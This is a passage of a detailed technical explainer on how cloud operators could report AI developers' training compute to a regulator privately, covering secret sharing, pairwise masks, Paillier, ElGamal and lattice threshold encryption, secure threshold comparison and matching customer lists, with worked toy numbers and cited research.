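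*Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) analyses a design in which the server recovers only the sum of the masks of participants who did not drop out. Each participant must first send an encoded key to every other participant, which means twelve messages for four operators.

A regulator probably would not want a total for only the surviving operators, though. In federated learning, a few missing phones out of several hundred hardly affect the result, but in the example, losing D changes the total from 108 to 93 and the answer from "yes" to "no". If D then recovered and the operators ran the sum again, the regulator could subtract 93 from 108 and learn D's figure. With a handful of operators legally required to report, it would be simpler to wait for D, fine it if it was late, and start again with new masks if its system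 had failed. The regulator could then omit the second mask and the recovery step.

### What it costs

Bonawitz and colleagues tested a prototype on a workstation, with 500 simulated phones that each contributed a list of 100,000 numbers. When no phone dropped out, the computation took each phone 0.85 seconds and the server 2 seconds. The server needed 62 seconds when 10 percent of the phones dropped out and 143 seconds when 30 percent did, because it had to recalculate the masks between each missing phone and each remaining one. In a test between distant data centers, with hardly any dropouts, the whole process took about 15 seconds and each participant exchanged 0.95 megabytes.

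Generating masks took nearly all the computing time, because each simulated phone had to produce about 50 million random numbers. For a sum about one developer, operator A needs three random numbers, or four with the second mask.

The amount of data is just as small. According to Bonawitz and colleagues, each participant sends and receives

2n·a_K + (5n − 4)·a_S + m·⌈log₂ R⌉ bits

where n is the number of participants, a_K the length of a public key, a_S the length of a secret share, and m the number of figures each participant contributes. The last term is the combined length of the m masked figures, with the length of each rounded up to a whole bit. With four operators, one figure, a modulus of 1,000, and keys and shares of 256 bits, this comes to 6,154 bits, or about 770 bytes. If the operators reported on 120 developers at once and used 64 bits for each figure, it would come to about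 1.7 kilobytes, less than a short email.

Cryptographers have made these sums much faster since 2017, mainly for larger groups. In *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024), each participant sends its contribution once and can then go offline, while a small committee helps the server remove the masks. With 1,000 participants, the server's computation took 0.31 seconds. *DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) returns to secret shares. Participants send shares of the data itself to a committee, which adds them and returns only subtotals, much like the three servers in the first example. In simulations with 100,000 participants and 100,000 numbers each, DisAgg was 4.6 times as fast as OPA.

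Other recent work reduces the committee's burden. With 1,024 participants, *Lighthouse* (Garg, Kavousi and colleagues, 2026) cut server-to-committee traffic to less than a hundredth of what two earlier protocols needed. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a protocol that supports eight million participants and lets the committee check the server's work in under a second.

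Four operators don't need most of this speed, but they might value a protocol in which each of them sends only one message. Every further message is another chance for a company's system to fail or for its lawyers to ask for a delay. *TACITA* (Madathil, Lazzaretti and colleagues, 2025) presents such a protocol. It also protects against a server that tampers with the encrypted figures, which operators that distrust the regulator might want too.

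### Choosing between shares and masks

The two methods differ mostly in who has to take part and for how long.

| | Secret shares | Pairwise masks |
|---|---|---|
| Servers needed | Several, under separate control; three in the example | One, which can be the regulator's |
| Rounds for each operator | One message to each server, after which the operator can go offline | Key exchange, then one message; four rounds with Bonawitz and colleagues' recovery |
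| If an operator sends nothing | The servers can still add the other figures | The sum is meaningless until a quorum helps remove the missing operator's masks |
| If a server fails | The additive version stops; Shamir's version continues with a quorum | The regulator has to restart the server or the protocol |
| Who learns the total | Whoever receives enough subtotals, or nobody | Whoever runs the server |

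Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou count eight rounds instead of four for Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol, apparently because they count messages to and from the server separately.

Researchers in federated learning had good reasons to prefer masks. With secret shares, each participant has to send every server a share as large as its original data, which is a heavy burden for a phone with millions of numbers to report. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou add that making sure most of the servers do not collude is logistically complicated. The amount of data is not a problem when each operator has only one number per developer. Collusion is still a concern, and the operators and the regulator would have to agree on who runs the servers, as the Danish beet growers and Danisco did.

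Masks suit a regulator that wants the exact total and has the right to see it. Once it has the four messages, it can add them and get 108, and the operators cannot limit it to learning only the answer "yes". They could have an outside organisation add the messages and pass on only that answer, but the organisation would then know the total and might reveal it.

With secret shares, the total can stay hidden. The subtotals in the first example, 940, 412 and 756, are secret shares of 108. If the servers don't announce them, nobody knows the total, but the servers can still calculate with it. To subtract the threshold of 100, server 1 changes its 940 to 840, and the three servers then hold shares of 8. They can then run a secure comparison, a protocol that reveals only whether the total is above the threshold.

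The servers can also carry a hidden total forward from one quarter to the next. Each server keeps its subtotal and adds new shares to it, so the servers can total the compute used over a model's entire training without anyone seeing how much the developer used in any one quarter. With masks, the regulator would see a new total every time it asked.

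## Adding encrypted figures when nobody holds the whole key

Secret sharing requires several servers to keep their shares safe for as long as a model is in training. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting anyone add figures while they stay encrypted. Each operator encrypts its figure, sends it to the regulator and goes offline. The regulator adds the four encrypted figures, and whoever holds the decryption key decrypts only the total.

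### Paillier's scheme

The best-known scheme for adding encrypted numbers comes from *Public-Key Cryptosystems Based on Composite Degree Residuosity Classes* (Paillier, 1999). NCC Group's *The Paillier Cryptosystem with Applications to Threshold ECDSA* (2023) explains how to generate the keys. The key's owner picks two secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product, n. The private key is λ, the least common multiple of p − 1 and q − 1. With the toy primes 11 and 13, n is 143 and λ is 60.

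To encrypt a figure m, an operator picks a random number r that shares no factor with n and computes

c = (1 + n)^m · r^n (mod n²)

Here n² is 20,449. The four operators' ciphertexts, as cryptographers call encrypted values, might be these:

| Operator | Figure | Random r | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 2 | 5,233 |
| B | 31 | 3 | 14,569 |
| C | 24 | 5 | 7,275 |
| D | 15 | 7 | 11,299 |

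The factor (1 + n)^m contains the figure m. It equals 1 + mn modulo n², because every other term of the expansion is a multiple of n². The factor r^n hides m. Without a fresh r, a rival could encrypt every possible figure with the public key and see which one gave 5,233.

Multiplying ciphertexts adds the figures because the exponents add up:

(1 + n)^38 · (1 + n)^31 = (1 + n)^69

The random factors merge into a new random factor. Multiplying all four ciphertexts gives 8,548 modulo 20,449, which is an encryption of 108.

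To decrypt, the key's owner raises 8,548 to the power 60 and gets 6,436. That power turns any r^n into 1, so only the part with the figures is left. The owner subtracts 1 and divides by 143 to get 45, which is 108 × 60 modulo 143. The owner then multiplies by 31 to undo the 60, since 60 × 31 is 1 modulo 143. The result is 1,395, or 108 modulo 143. As with shares and masks, the total has to stay below the modulus, here 143.

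Anyone who can factor 143 can work out the private key. A real system would use an n of about 3,072 bits, or 925 digits, which nobody knows how to factor on an ordinary computer. Each ciphertext is then twice as long as n, at 768 bytes. One ciphertext can hold 47 separate 64-bit figures, so an operator could report on 120 developers in three ciphertexts, or about 2.3 kilobytes.

The weakness is that the key that decrypts the total also decrypts each operator's figure. If its owner raises A's ciphertext, 5,233, to the power 60 and follows the same steps, the result is A's figure, 38. A regulator with both the key and the ciphertexts can read every figure, so the operators might as well have reported to it in confidence. Giving the key to someone else only moves the problem. For a long time, Estonia decrypted all its internet ballots with one key inside a secure device. *REACTIVE*, a paper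 by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira on key holders in elections, points out that the secrecy of the votes then depended entirely on that device.

### One key in three parts

Threshold encryption splits the key among several parties, so that a quorum of them can decrypt together without ever assembling it. *Efficient Protocols based on Probabilistic Encryption using Composite Degree Residue Classes* (Damgård and Jurik, 2000) gives a threshold version of Paillier's scheme and applies it to electronic voting.

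In the toy case, it helps to replace 60 with 1,860, which is a multiple of 60 and one more than a multiple of 143. Raising a ciphertext to the power 1,860 removes the random factor and leaves 1 + 143m, with no factor of 60 to remove from m. Suppose the regulator, an association of the operators and an independent body each hold one part of 1,860.

1. In key generation, the holders obtain random-looking parts of 1,860, say 4,217, 2,930 and 3,293. These sum to 10,440, which is 1,860 modulo 8,580, and powers modulo 20,449 repeat after 8,580 steps.
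2. The operators encrypt their figures with the public key and publish the ciphertexts. Anyone can multiply them and get 8,548.
3. Each holder raises 8,548 to the power of its own part and announces the result, called a partial decryption. The regulator gets 20,395, the association 8,174 and the independent body 14,103.
4. Anyone can multiply the three partial decryptions, which gives 15,445 modulo 20,449. That is 1 + 108 × 143, so the total is 108.

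The holders have applied their key parts only to the product, so nobody has decrypted A's 5,233. Decryption in this version needs all three holders, but a smaller quorum is enough if they share the key with Shamir's scheme instead.

Key generation is the awkward step, because whoever picks 11 and 13 knows the private key. The holders can trust a dealer to pick the primes, hand out the parts of the private key and then delete everything, or they can run a more complicated protocol that produces n without any of them learning its factors.

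ElGamal encryption, which most electronic voting systems now use, makes this much easier. Each holder picks a secret number s and publishes g^s for an agreed base g. Everyone then multiplies the published numbers to get one public key. The matching private key is the sum of the secrets, which nobody calculates. Benaloh and colleagues say the procedure fits in a dozen lines of Python. To add figures with ElGamal, operators put them in an exponent, and whoever decrypts the result must find the total by trying possible values. That would be hopeless for a 26-digit count of operations but is quick when the total is 108.

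A dishonest holder can subvert this simple procedure by waiting for the others to publish, then choosing a number that cancels theirs and leaves a public key whose private key it alone knows. To guard against this, each holder usually proves that it knows the secret behind its own number. Benaloh and colleagues found that a 2013 protocol, one of the few published for generating election keys with a flexible quorum, was open to an attack of this kind when most of the holders were dishonest.

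### Who holds the parts

If the regulator, the association and the independent body must all take part, no two of them can read A's figure. But any one of them can block the answer, by accident or on purpose.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025) could not count the votes in its own election because one of three trustees lost his part of the key, and all three parts were necessary. The association had to hold the election again. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reported that it would need only two of the three trustees for the new vote.

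An association of cloud companies could lose its key, as professional cryptographers have, and an operator with a stake in the developer might even benefit from the loss. With a quorum of two out of three, no single holder could block decryption by losing or withholding its key, but the regulator and the independent body could then open A's figure without the operators. Five holders with a quorum of three could still decrypt after losing two keys, if operators and the regulator could find five organisations that both sides accept.

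The mathematics does not prevent a quorum from decrypting a single figure, because 5,233 is as valid an input as 8,548. Each holder therefore has to check what it is decrypting. It should multiply the four published ciphertexts itself and refuse to decrypt anything except the product. Checking for 5,233 on a list of forbidden numbers is not enough, because a dishonest regulator could multiply it by a fresh encryption of zero and get a new ciphertext that still decrypts to 38. Each holder should also refuse to decrypt a second total that leaves out one of the operators.

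Experience from elections suggests that key holders often don't check what they are asked to decrypt. In Franklin County, Idaho, in 2022, citizens acted as key holders using devices and software that officials had given them. The election administrator kept the devices in its safes, along with copies of the keys on thumb drives. In Switzerland, Swiss Post holds four keys on machines with four different operating systems, while the cantons hold others. That protects against a flaw in one operating system, but Swiss Post's teams seem to answer to the same management. Benaloh and colleagues conclude that probably nobody would notice if an authority asked for extra decryptions.

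Operators are better placed than those citizens to hold parts of the key. They employ security engineers and can write their own software, and each has a commercial reason to refuse if someone tries to decrypt its figure. So there is a good case for giving some of the parts to operators, although an operator has less reason to protect a competitor's figure than its own.

Benaloh and colleagues prefer to put the key parts in enclaves from several manufacturers. The enclaves would decrypt anything the administrator asked them to, but would keep a signed log of every decryption and destroy their key parts at the end. An auditor could then check the log to see whether anyone had decrypted 5,233. This would detect misuse only after A's figure had been revealed, and the log is only as trustworthy as the hardware.

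### Lattice schemes

A large enough quantum computer could break Paillier's scheme by factoring n, and it would also break ElGamal. Someone could copy the operators' ciphertexts now and decrypt them once such a machine exists. This is a minor concern for figures that soon go out of date, but a regulator building a system to last would probably prefer a scheme without this weakness.

Cryptographers believe that schemes built on lattices (regular grids of points in a space with very many dimensions) resist quantum computers. Two such schemes, BFV and CKKS, can multiply encrypted numbers as well as add them, so a regulator could compute much more than a sum. Their security comes from noise. A secret key is easy to find from a set of exact equations, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it when every equation is slightly wrong.

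Here is a toy version with a single secret number, 53, which three holders have divided into 21, 14 and 18. The operators multiply their figures by 1,000 before encrypting them, to leave room for noise. After adding, the encrypted total is a pair of numbers:

a = 611 and b = 611 × 53 + 108,000 + 4 = 140,387

The 4 is the noise. To decrypt, each holder multiplies 611 by its part of the key, which gives 12,831, 8,554 and 10,998. Subtracting all three from 140,387 leaves 108,004. BFV rounds that to exactly 108. CKKS treats the noise as a small error in the answer and returns 108.004.

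But these partial decryptions reveal the key, because anyone can divide 12,831 by 611 and get 21. Each holder must therefore add extra noise to its partial decryption. If the three add 210, −145 and 62, the subtraction leaves 107,877, which still rounds to 108.

The extra noise also has to hide the original 4. Anyone who knows the total is 108 and sees 108,004 can tell that the noise is 4. They can subtract 108,004 from 140,387 and divide by 611 to get the whole secret, 53. A real key has thousands of unknown numbers, but an attacker who learns the noise can still solve for them with ordinary algebra.

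### How released decryptions leaked keys

*A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González, 2026) traces how cryptographers gradually saw how serious this was. In 2021, Li and Micciancio showed that CKKS can leak its key through its answers, because they contain the noise. Most cryptographers thought that exact schemes such as BFV were safe, since rounding removes the noise. In 2024, two groups showed that exact schemes can leak too if decryption fails often enough, because the failures help an attacker estimate the noise. The groups recovered keys from several widely used software libraries.

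Both groups warned that quorum decryption is especially vulnerable. An ordinary user of BFV sees the rounded result, 108, but anyone who collects the partial decryptions sees the number before rounding.

The standard remedy is to add far more noise. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues follow a guideline under which the extra noise is typically 2^64, or about 18 billion billion, times as large as the noise already in the ciphertext. The scheme then needs much longer numbers to keep the answer readable. In one of their settings, these numbers had 240 bits, and a single ciphertext holding 16,384 figures would take up nearly a megabyte. The 2024 work predicted that the extra noise would degrade CKKS more than BFV, but Morona-Mínguez and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well for sums.

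The computing time is still manageable. With 16 participants who each contributed 1.6 million numbers, encryption took 1.1 seconds per participant, addition took 0.24 seconds and joint decryption took 2.5 seconds per participant. These timings assume everyone is semi-honest. Key generation took 4.4 milliseconds, because each holder picks its own secret and the joint key is the sum of those secrets, as in ElGamal.

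Some such systems still use much less noise. *HE-OFT* (2026), a system for jointly adapting AI models to private data, adds noise only eight times as large as that of a fresh ciphertext, the value its software library uses in its own tests. If an attacker can have the same ciphertext decrypted repeatedly, the extra noise averages out and the original noise remains. By the paper's estimate, this would take about 500,000 decryptions with a quorum of ten. A regulator checking 120 developers every quarter would need only 480 decryptions a year, and holders could refuse to decrypt the same total twice.

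*Tulva* (2026) proposes a quorum decryption scheme that adds only what it calls a moderate amount of noise, and proves that this is enough under stated conditions. For the operators' four figures, the very large noise would be practical anyway. The more realistic danger is that an engineer accepts a library's default setting without knowing that it is too low.

### NIST's work on threshold cryptography

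A regulator would normally avoid such choices by following an official standard, but none yet exists for quorum decryption of homomorphic ciphertexts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose encryption standards governments and companies follow worldwide, is still collecting proposals.

*NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited teams in January to submit schemes in which several parties each hold part of a key. The call covers lattice-based homomorphic encryption as well as signatures and ordinary encryption. Each team must supply a specification, open-source code, performance tests and a list of relevant patents, and prove that its scheme withstands parties that break the protocol. NIST wants reference material that could inform later recommendations, so a successful submission would not automatically become a standard.

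NIST had listed 60 preliminary entries by the third round of preview talks, which ended on 13 October 2026. Five of them, including Tulva, concern fully homomorphic encryption, which allows any computation on encrypted data. Two of the five teams, Pantheria and Zama, have said that patents may apply. Another entry offers quorum decryption for a scheme that, like Paillier's, is designed mainly for adding.

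The original timetable set a deadline of 19 October for complete submissions and expected a first report around 2027. As of late November, NIST had not confirmed the deadlines. NIST plans to disallow the quantum-vulnerable encryption in its own standards by 2035. Paillier's scheme was never part of those standards, but a US agency may hesitate to buy a new system with the same weakness.

### Encryption or secret sharing

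Quorum decryption still requires several organisations that will not conspire, as secret sharing does. If enough key holders cooperate, they can decrypt A's ciphertext, just as enough servers can rebuild A's figure from its shares.

This approach is easier for the operators because each sends one message to one place. The regulator can store the ciphertexts for months without being able to read them, and when new ones arrive, it multiplies them into the encrypted running total. Unlike the servers in a secret-sharing system, the key holders do nothing until someone needs the total. If the ciphertexts are public, any operator can also check the regulator's addition.

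In return, the holders have to create the key correctly and keep it from being stolen or lost. One key may also cover every developer and every quarter, so thieves who stole enough of its parts could decrypt every ciphertext they had copied. With secret sharing, servers can delete each operator's shares after adding them, so an intruder who breaks in later finds only shares of the total. The holders could limit the damage by making a new key for each model and destroying it when training ends, but they would have to hold more key ceremonies and would have more chances to lose a part.

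Secret sharing is also simpler to compute, and its security doesn't rely on any mathematical problem being hard to solve. The servers add short numbers, while Paillier's scheme raises numbers hundreds of digits long to very large powers. With four operators the difference is a fraction of a second, so the choice should depend more on what arithmetic a regulator needs after the sum. Paillier's scheme can multiply a hidden figure by a known number but not by another hidden figure. Lattice schemes can multiply two hidden figures, and so can servers holding secret shares if they exchange further messages.

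If the operators and the regulator can agree on three organisations to run servers for years, secret sharing is the easier system to build and explain. Encryption suits a regulator that wants to collect figures on its own server and call on other organisations only a few times a year. For a plain sum, Paillier's scheme or ElGamal would then be enough. Both use much smaller messages than a lattice scheme and have no noise to manage.

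## Revealing only whether the total crosses the threshold

If the law entitles the regulator only to a "yes" or a "no", nobody may reconstruct the total of 108. The servers that hold its shares must use a secure comparison to check whether it exceeds 100 without revealing it. The computer scientist Andrew Yao posed this problem in 1982, when he asked how two millionaires could learn who was richer without telling each other their wealth.

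### Why comparing is harder than adding

Subtraction is as easy as addition on shares or ciphertexts, so subtracting the threshold of 100 from the hidden total of 108 requires no messages and gives a hidden 8. But nobody can tell from one share, or from a ciphertext, whether the hidden number is above or below zero. Revealing the 8 would also reveal the total, since anyone who knows the threshold could add it back.

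A sum changes in step with the figures that go into it, but the answer to "is the total more than 100?" changes only when the total goes from 100 to 101, and is the same for 101 as for 500. That answer depends on individual digits. *ORQ* (2025), which presents a system for analysing private data, illustrates this by comparing 7 and 5, which are 0111 and 0101 in binary. Reading from the left, they first differ at the third digit, where 7 has a 1 and 5 has a 0, so 7 is larger.

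The servers could do the same if they had shares of every digit, but they hold 108 as one shared number. *How to Split a Shared Secret into Shared Bits in Constant-Round* (Damgård, Fitzi and colleagues, 2005) gives a method for turning a shared number into shared digits in a fixed number of rounds (exchanges of messages among the servers). *Multiparty Computation for Interval, Equality, and Comparison without Bit-Decomposition Protocol* (Nishide and Ohta, 2007) presents a more efficient method that needs only the digits of a random number, which the servers can prepare before any figures arrive.

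### One comparison from start to finish

The example below follows a version of that method from a survey by Malten, Ugurbil and de Vega, in *More efficient comparison protocols for MPC*. It continues with the three servers that used Shamir's scheme modulo 1,009 and now hold the shares 335, 562 and 789 of the total.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Number behind the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
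| Total | 335 | 562 | 789 | 108 |
| Twice (100 − total) | 539 | 85 | 640 | 993 |
| Random number | 863 | 104 | 354 | 613 |
| Sum of the last two rows | 393 | 189 | 994 | 597 |

1. Each server subtracts its share from 100 and doubles the result. The hidden number is now 2 × (−8), which is 993 modulo 1,009. Because the modulus is odd, a negative number comes out odd after doubling and a positive one comes out even. The second developer's 85, for instance, would give 30. The servers therefore need only the last binary digit of the hidden number. (With this modulus, the method works only if the total is within 504 of the threshold.)
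2. Each server adds its share of the random number, 613, which nobody knows. The servers announce the results, and anyone can work out that they are shares of 597. Since the random number could have been anything from 0 to 1,008, the 597 reveals nothing about the total.
3. The servers compare the public 597 with the hidden 613, digit by digit. The public number is smaller whenever the addition in step 2 wrapped around, as it did here. The servers learn only shares of the answer.
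4. The hidden number is odd if one or all three of these statements are true: the public number is odd, the random number is odd, and the public number is smaller. Here all three are true. The servers calculate this on shares and open the result, which is 1, for "yes".

With the second developer's 85, the servers would have announced 643, which is odd but larger than 613. Only two of the statements would then be true, so the servers would reveal a 0.

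The servers make the random number's ten binary digits one at a time, using a method that Bogetoft and colleagues describe. For each digit, every server shares a random number of its own, and these add up to a number u that nobody knows. The servers multiply u by itself and open the result, say 400. Modulo 1,009, u must then be either 20 or 989, which is the same as −20. Dividing u by 20 therefore gives 1 or −1, and nobody can tell which. The servers add 1 and halve the result to get a hidden digit that is equally likely to be 1 or 0. If the ten digits make a number above 1,008, the servers start again.

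### Comparing the digits

Step 3 is where most of the work lies. The servers know the digits of 597 and hold shares of the digits of 613:

| Place | 512 | 256 | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 597 (public) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 613 (hidden) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Digits match (hidden) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

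Write c_i and r_i for the digits of the public and the random number, and e_i for the entry in the last row. Then

(c < r) = Σ_i (1 − c_i) · r_i · Π_{j>i} e_j

A term equals 1 only if the public number has a 0 in that place, the random number has a 1, and all higher digits match. That happens only in the 32s place, so the sum is 1. The public number has the larger digit in the 16s place, but this doesn't affect the result because the numbers already differ in the 32s place.

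The servers can compute their shares of each e_i without exchanging messages, because e_i is either r_i or 1 − r_i, depending on the public digit. But the formula also multiplies hidden numbers together, which the servers can't do by adding shares.

Beaver (1992), in *Efficient Multiparty Protocols Using Circuit Randomization*, solved this by having the servers multiply random numbers in advance and correct the result later. They prepare shares of two random numbers and of their product, a set now known as a Beaver triple. Suppose the triple is 20, 30 and 600, and the servers want to multiply a hidden 6 by a hidden 7. They open the differences 20 − 6 = 14 and 30 − 7 = 23, which reveal nothing because 20 and 30 were random. Then

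6 × 7 = (20 − 14) × (30 − 23) = 600 − 14 × 30 − 23 × 20 + 14 × 23 = 42

Only the 600, the 30 and the 20 on the right are hidden, and they are multiplied only by public numbers, if at all, so each server can calculate its share of 42 without communicating with the others. The multiplication takes one round of communication, in which the servers reveal the two differences. They can do any number of independent multiplications in the same round, but each needs a fresh triple. If the servers reused the 20 to hide another number, the two revealed differences would show how far apart the hidden numbers were.

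Going through the digits from left to right would take about one round per digit. It is faster to combine neighbouring digits into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. When two groups merge, the public number is smaller in the merged group if it is smaller in the higher one, or if the higher ones match and it is smaller in the lower one. The merged groups match if both parts match. Each merger therefore takes at most two multiplications. For numbers with ℓ binary digits, where ℓ is a power of two, Malten and colleagues count log₂ ℓ rounds and 2ℓ − log₂ ℓ − 2 multiplications:

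| Binary digits | Multiplications | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11 | 3 |
| 16 | 26 | 4 |
| 32 | 57 | 5 |
| 64 | 120 | 6 |

Opening the masked number, combining the three statements and opening the answer add three more rounds, so a 32-digit comparison takes about eight rounds in total. Malten and colleagues also propose comparing two digits at a time. This moves part of the work into the preparation, halves the multiplications during the comparison and saves a round.

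The number of binary digits depends on the unit. A count of 10^26 operations has 87 binary digits, while a count of 108 units of 10^24 operations has only seven. But very large units cause rounding errors. If ten operators each round to the nearest 10^24 operations, the total can be off by as much as 5 units. Reporting in units of 10^22 cuts the maximum error to 0.05 of the larger unit and adds about seven digits, which requires one more round of communication.

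### Other ways to compare

Yao's own solution, the garbled circuit, suits two organisations that each hold one share of the total. The first writes the calculation as a circuit of simple logic gates that adds the two shares and compares the result with 100. For each wire, it picks two random keys, one standing for 0 and one for 1. It then encrypts every gate so that a pair of input keys unlocks only the matching output key. The second organisation gets one key for each input wire and works through the circuit, without knowing what its keys stand for, until it reaches a "yes" or "no". To get the keys for its own share, it uses oblivious transfer, a protocol that lets it pick one of two keys without the sender learning which.

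The number of rounds in a garbled circuit doesn't grow with the number of digits, which helps when the two organisations are far apart, but they have to send more data. Malten and colleagues describe a four-round version for several servers, in which each server sends each of the others a key for every digit. With three servers, 32 digits and 128-bit keys, each server sends about a kilobyte. Newer methods for two parties send far less. *Efficient 2PC for Constant Round Secure Equality Testing and Comparison* (2025) reports 384 bits for a 32-digit comparison, not counting the preparation.

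Damgård, Geisler and Krøigaard (2007), in *Efficient and Secure Comparison for On-Line Auctions*, use homomorphic encryption instead. One party encrypts its number digit by digit. For every place, the other party calculates, under encryption,

c_i − r_i + 1 + (the number of higher places where the digits differ)

For 597 and 613, this is 0 − 1 + 1 + 0 = 0 at place 32 and more than zero everywhere else. If 597 had been the larger number, no place would have given a zero. The second party scrambles the nonzero results and shuffles the places, so the owner of the key learns only whether there was a zero. *Homomorphic encryption and secure comparison* (2008), by the same researchers, reports that two parties took 0.28 seconds to compare 16-digit numbers. The original encryption scheme was insecure, so anyone building on this work needs the researchers' later note, *A correction to "Efficient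 and Secure Comparison for On-Line Auctions"* (2008).

A regulator that stores encrypted totals would probably prefer encryption-based comparison because it wouldn't need to set up servers for secret shares. If several parties each hold part of the key, they can use the protocols in *Practical and secure solutions for integer comparison*, which take encrypted digits and return an encrypted answer. The parties then decrypt only that answer.

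Function secret sharing splits the comparison itself into shares. Before the figures arrive, someone who knows the random number 613 turns the question "is this smaller than 613?" into two keys and gives one to each of two servers. Neither key alone reveals 613. Once the servers have opened the 597, each applies its key to it and gets a share of the answer, with no further messages. This is very fast, but *Efficient Multi-Party Secure Comparison over Different Domains with Preprocessing Assistance* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) notes that it works for two or three servers and does not extend to larger groups.

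### Running time

Protocols that work on shares have needed fewer and fewer rounds. Wang and colleagues count 44 for one from 2006, 15 for Nishide and Ohta's, and 2 for the faster of their own. Theirs rely on a dealer, an extra party that prepares the shared random numbers, takes no part in the comparison and must not collude with any server. They measured how long 10,000 comparisons took on simulated networks, using the other of their two protocols:

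| Binary digits | Protection against | Local network (1 ms delay) | Long-distance network (100 ms delay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Semi-honest servers | 0.27 s | 6.1 s |
| 32 | Malicious servers | 1.1 s | 11.4 s |
| 64 | Semi-honest servers | 0.75 s | 13.1 s |
| 64 | Malicious servers | 3.1 s | 26.2 s |

Protection against servers that cheat made the comparisons two to four times as slow.

If ten operators report every month on 120 developers, the servers add up 1,200 figures each month and make 120 comparisons, one for each developer. That is 1,440 comparisons a year, so Wang and colleagues' batch of 10,000 would last nearly seven years. The number of operators hardly matters, because the servers compare only the totals. Most of the time for each comparison is spent waiting for messages, and eight rounds, each delayed by 100 milliseconds, take 0.8 seconds.

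Without a dealer, the servers have to prepare the random numbers themselves, which Wang and colleagues say can take several or even dozens of times as much work as the comparison. Even at fifty times the slowest result in the table, seven years of comparisons would take only 22 minutes. Computing time is therefore no obstacle to running the comparison every week. A regulator might want to do so because a developer that uses 108 units in 90 days adds 36 in a month and could be well past the threshold by the next monthly check.

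### Where to draw the line

The threshold is public, so the servers can subtract a different one from the same hidden total for each law, testing against 10 for the EU and 100 for California and New York in the same rounds. If the laws count different kinds of work, however, operators have to supply a separate figure for each law. The operators and the regulator should also fix the list of thresholds in advance, because a regulator that could keep choosing new ones could narrow down the exact total.

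Measurement error is harder to deal with. Suppose each operator's figure has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 5 percent, and that errors follow a bell curve. If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total has a typical error of only 2.6 percent. If all four operators make the same mistake, for instance by assuming the same wrong utilization, nothing cancels and the total is off by the full 5 percent. The chance of a wrong answer is then:

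| True total | Correct answer | Wrong if errors are independent | Wrong if errors are the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | No | 22% | 34% |
| 108 | Yes | 0.2% | 7% |

The protocol gives the same "no" for a total of 99 as for a total of 5. The regulator could instead ask which of three bands the total falls in, such as below 90, 90 to 110, and above 110. The example's 108 would fall in the middle band, and the regulator could then ask the operators for better measurements from their hardware counters before accusing the developer. Three bands need two comparisons, or one test of whether the total lies inside the middle band. Yu, Lu and colleagues developed protocols for such interval tests in *SIM*.

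Bands are useful only if the figures are fairly accurate. With the 30 percent error that the European Commission accepts, the middle band would have to run from 77 to 143, which would include both the first developer's 108 and the second developer's 85. With errors that large, better measurement would help the regulator more than any change to the protocol.

### Who receives the answer

In the Danish auction, all three servers learned the result of every comparison. When adding up compute, the servers can instead send their shares of the final digit only to the regulator, which combines them. This is probably better if operators run the servers, because an operator doesn't need to know that a competitor's customer has crossed the threshold, and might warn the developer. The regulator would still have to tell the developer, so that the developer can dispute a wrong "yes".

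The servers can also release more information only when the total crosses the threshold. Before opening the final digit, they multiply it by the hidden total. The regulator receives 1 × 108 = 108 for the first developer and 0 × 85 = 0 for the second. This takes one more multiplication, and it shows the regulator how far above the threshold a developer is while revealing nothing else about the totals of those below it. If the law allowed, and the servers had kept each operator's shares, they could release the four operators' separate figures in the same way. The regulator would then have leads that a "yes" alone doesn't provide, but only for developers that had crossed the threshold.

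## Recognising the same developer or job at different operators

All the protocols so far start with four figures for one developer, so someone must already have matched that developer's customer records across operators. This is easy if the regulator names the developer. Each operator looks up the name and enters its figure, or zero if it has no such customer, and the addition goes ahead as before.

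The drawback is that every operator learns which developer the regulator is asking about, and one of them might warn that developer. The simplest remedy is to have operators report each month on a fixed list of, say, 120 developers, so that a question about one developer doesn't suggest that the regulator suspects it.

A regulator can also use homomorphic encryption to hide which developer a single question is about. It sends each operator one ciphertext for every name on the list, with an encrypted 1 for the developer in question and an encrypted 0 for each of the others. Operator A multiplies each hidden number by its figure for that customer and adds up the results. That gives an encryption of 38, but A doesn't know which customer it has reported on. Several parties have to hold parts of the key, or the regulator could decrypt the 38. The operators would also want proof that the regulator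 had encrypted only one 1.

*Lightweight Techniques for Private Heavy Hitters* (Boneh, Boyle and colleagues, 2020) addresses a similar problem for browser companies. A company may want to count the users whose home pages have been changed by malware to a suspect site, without showing anyone its list of suspect sites, because sites that learned they were on it could take evasive action. The protocol hides the list from users' browsers, but it only counts users and doesn't add up amounts.

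A list can only cover developers someone thought to include. To find the others, operators have to match their customer records.

### Matching two customer lists

Call the developer in the example Heron, and the second developer, whose total was 85, Kestrel. Suppose A and B each have one other large customer:

| Customer | Compute at A | Compute at B |
|---|---|---|
| Heron | 38 | 31 |
| Kestrel | 5 | 60 |
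| Osprey | 12 | none |
| Wren | none | 9 |

Exchanging hashes of the company names instead of the names themselves would not protect them, because there are too few companies. B could hash the name of every known AI company and see which results were on A's list. An ordinary computer could do this in seconds, even with ten million names.

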